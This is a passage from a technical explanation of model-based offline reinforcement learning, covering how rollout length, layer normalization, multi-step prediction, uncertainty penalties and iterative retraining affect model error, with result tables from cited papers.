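where r̂_j is a predicted reward and q is the agent's current value estimate. At γ = 0.99, the last term has a weight of 0.97 for h = 3 and 0.08 for h = 256. Shorter rollouts therefore reduce the error from the transition model but rely more on q, whose errors carry over from one update to the next.

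In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) show how serious this can be in offline learning, where the agent can't add to its dataset. They train an ensemble of 100 networks on the same data and measure uncertainty by how much the networks' predictions disagree. A rollout continues until the disagreement exceeds its highest level on the dataset. In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

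They also tried fixed lengths. The table shows normalized scores for three simulated robots, with the type of dataset in brackets.

| Rollout length | Walker (medium) | Hopper (medium-expert) | Half-cheetah (medium-expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 71.2 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 98.7 |
| 256 | 60.2 | 115.8 | 108.0 |
| Until too uncertain | 106.4 | 114.8 | 109.5 |

Ni and colleagues found that value estimates were far too high at low uncertainty thresholds, which also keep rollouts short. The agent preferred actions that were missing from the data and whose values it had overestimated, and it could not try them to correct its estimates. Short rollouts do not harm every offline method, however. Many earlier methods combine them with a penalty for unfamiliar actions, and the best of these averaged 83.6 on the 12 main robot datasets, compared with 80.1 for Ni and colleagues' method. Ni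 and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset using scores from the real environment, which is common in this field but would be impossible without access to that environment.

### Keeping long rollouts from exploding

Long rollouts worked here partly because of layer normalization, which rescales the outputs of a network layer to a standard size. Ni and colleagues' networks predict the change in the state rather than the next state. With normalization, the vector of k features in the last hidden layer has length √k before the network's final operations, so each rollout step changes the predicted state by at most √k times the size of the output weights. The predicted state's distance from its starting point therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, whatever the value of L. This limits how wrong a prediction can be, but it doesn't make the prediction accurate.

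To measure the effect, Ni and colleagues compared each of six trained ensembles with real trajectories from three datasets, for a total of 18 setups. In each setup, they simulated 200 rollouts using the recorded actions and no uncertainty threshold.

| Setups in which the error exploded | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| At the 95th percentile of rollouts | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
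| At the median rollout | 12 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

In the two setups without an explosion at the 95th percentile, the models were trained on the most varied data and tested on random actions. Ensembles trained on narrower data tended to explode sooner. Because the actions came from recorded trajectories, the test does not cover policies that have learned to exploit the model. The uncertainty threshold is an additional safeguard against such policies because it ends a rollout when the networks begin to disagree.

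Another approach predicts several steps at once, as in the multi-step model of Asadi and colleagues. The model in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* takes the current state and a sequence of actions and outputs all the resulting states together. It never receives its own predictions as input, so the recursion d_{t+1} ≤ e + Ld_t does not apply. But it has to learn a harder function. The simulated humanoid in these experiments has 61 action variables, so a model that predicts five steps needs 305 action inputs.

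In the experiments, the multi-step models had lower prediction errors than a one-step model applied repeatedly, but their errors still rose with the number of steps. The agent did best with sequences of two or four steps and worse with five. Replacing the multi-step model with a one-step model reduced the score for walking from 954 to 22. This drop probably exaggerates the effect of prediction errors, because the agent improves its policy by differentiating through the simulated trajectory. With a one-step model, the derivatives are long products that can explode or vanish even when the predictions are good. The paper gives no performance guarantee for the multi-step method.

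### Penalties for uncertainty

A penalty discourages the agent from visiting states where the model may be wrong, but doesn't correct the model. Suppose that for a policy π, the one-step value error γ|(P̂−P)V| is at most u(s) in every state. By the simulation lemma, the model then overestimates the policy's value by at most the sum of u over the states that π visits in the model. Subtracting u from the reward at every step lowers the estimated value by exactly this sum, so the penalized estimate never exceeds the true value.

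The guarantee depends on u being large enough for every policy the planner considers. With neural networks, u is usually a multiple of the disagreement within an ensemble, and networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction. In five of Ni and colleagues' 18 setups, the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was below 0.6.

A large penalty can also make an agent avoid better actions. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays out half of the time. The networks disagree about ten times as much on the second machine, so an agent with a large penalty always plays the first, even if the second pays out more often. An agent that can still gather data needs a bonus for uncertainty instead. When Ni and colleagues added penalties to their own method, a small one left the average score on the 12 main robot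 datasets almost unchanged at 79.8, and the largest reduced it to 57.4. The best penalty varied a lot between tasks. The same moderate penalty raised the score on one hopper dataset from 54 to 106 and lowered it on a walker dataset from 106 to 78.

### Retraining on data from the current policy

None of these methods corrects the model in the states that a new policy visits, because that takes new data. The loss from planning depends on the model's errors on both the planned policy π̂ and the optimal policy π*, so the model has to be accurate in the states that either policy visits. Running π̂ provides data for π̂, but the data for π* have to come from exploration.

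*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) turns this idea into a procedure. In each round, the agent collects some transitions with its current policy and others from a fixed exploration distribution. It adds both to the earlier data, refits the model and plans again. The new policy may exploit model errors in states that the old data did not cover, but running it produces the data needed to correct them.

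This procedure has a guarantee that holds even if the errors don't have mean zero or cancel. Suppose some model of the chosen type would predict the data from all rounds well, and the fitting method does almost as well on average when it predicts each round's data before seeing them. Then the prediction errors are small on average over the rounds. If the exploration data also cover the states that π* visits, at least one of the policies must be close to optimal. The remaining loss depends on how well the best model of that type predicts the data and how thoroughly the exploration data cover those states.

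For neural networks, the assumption about the fitting method is the hardest to justify. Standard methods provably satisfy it when the training loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, but a neural network's training loss generally isn't.
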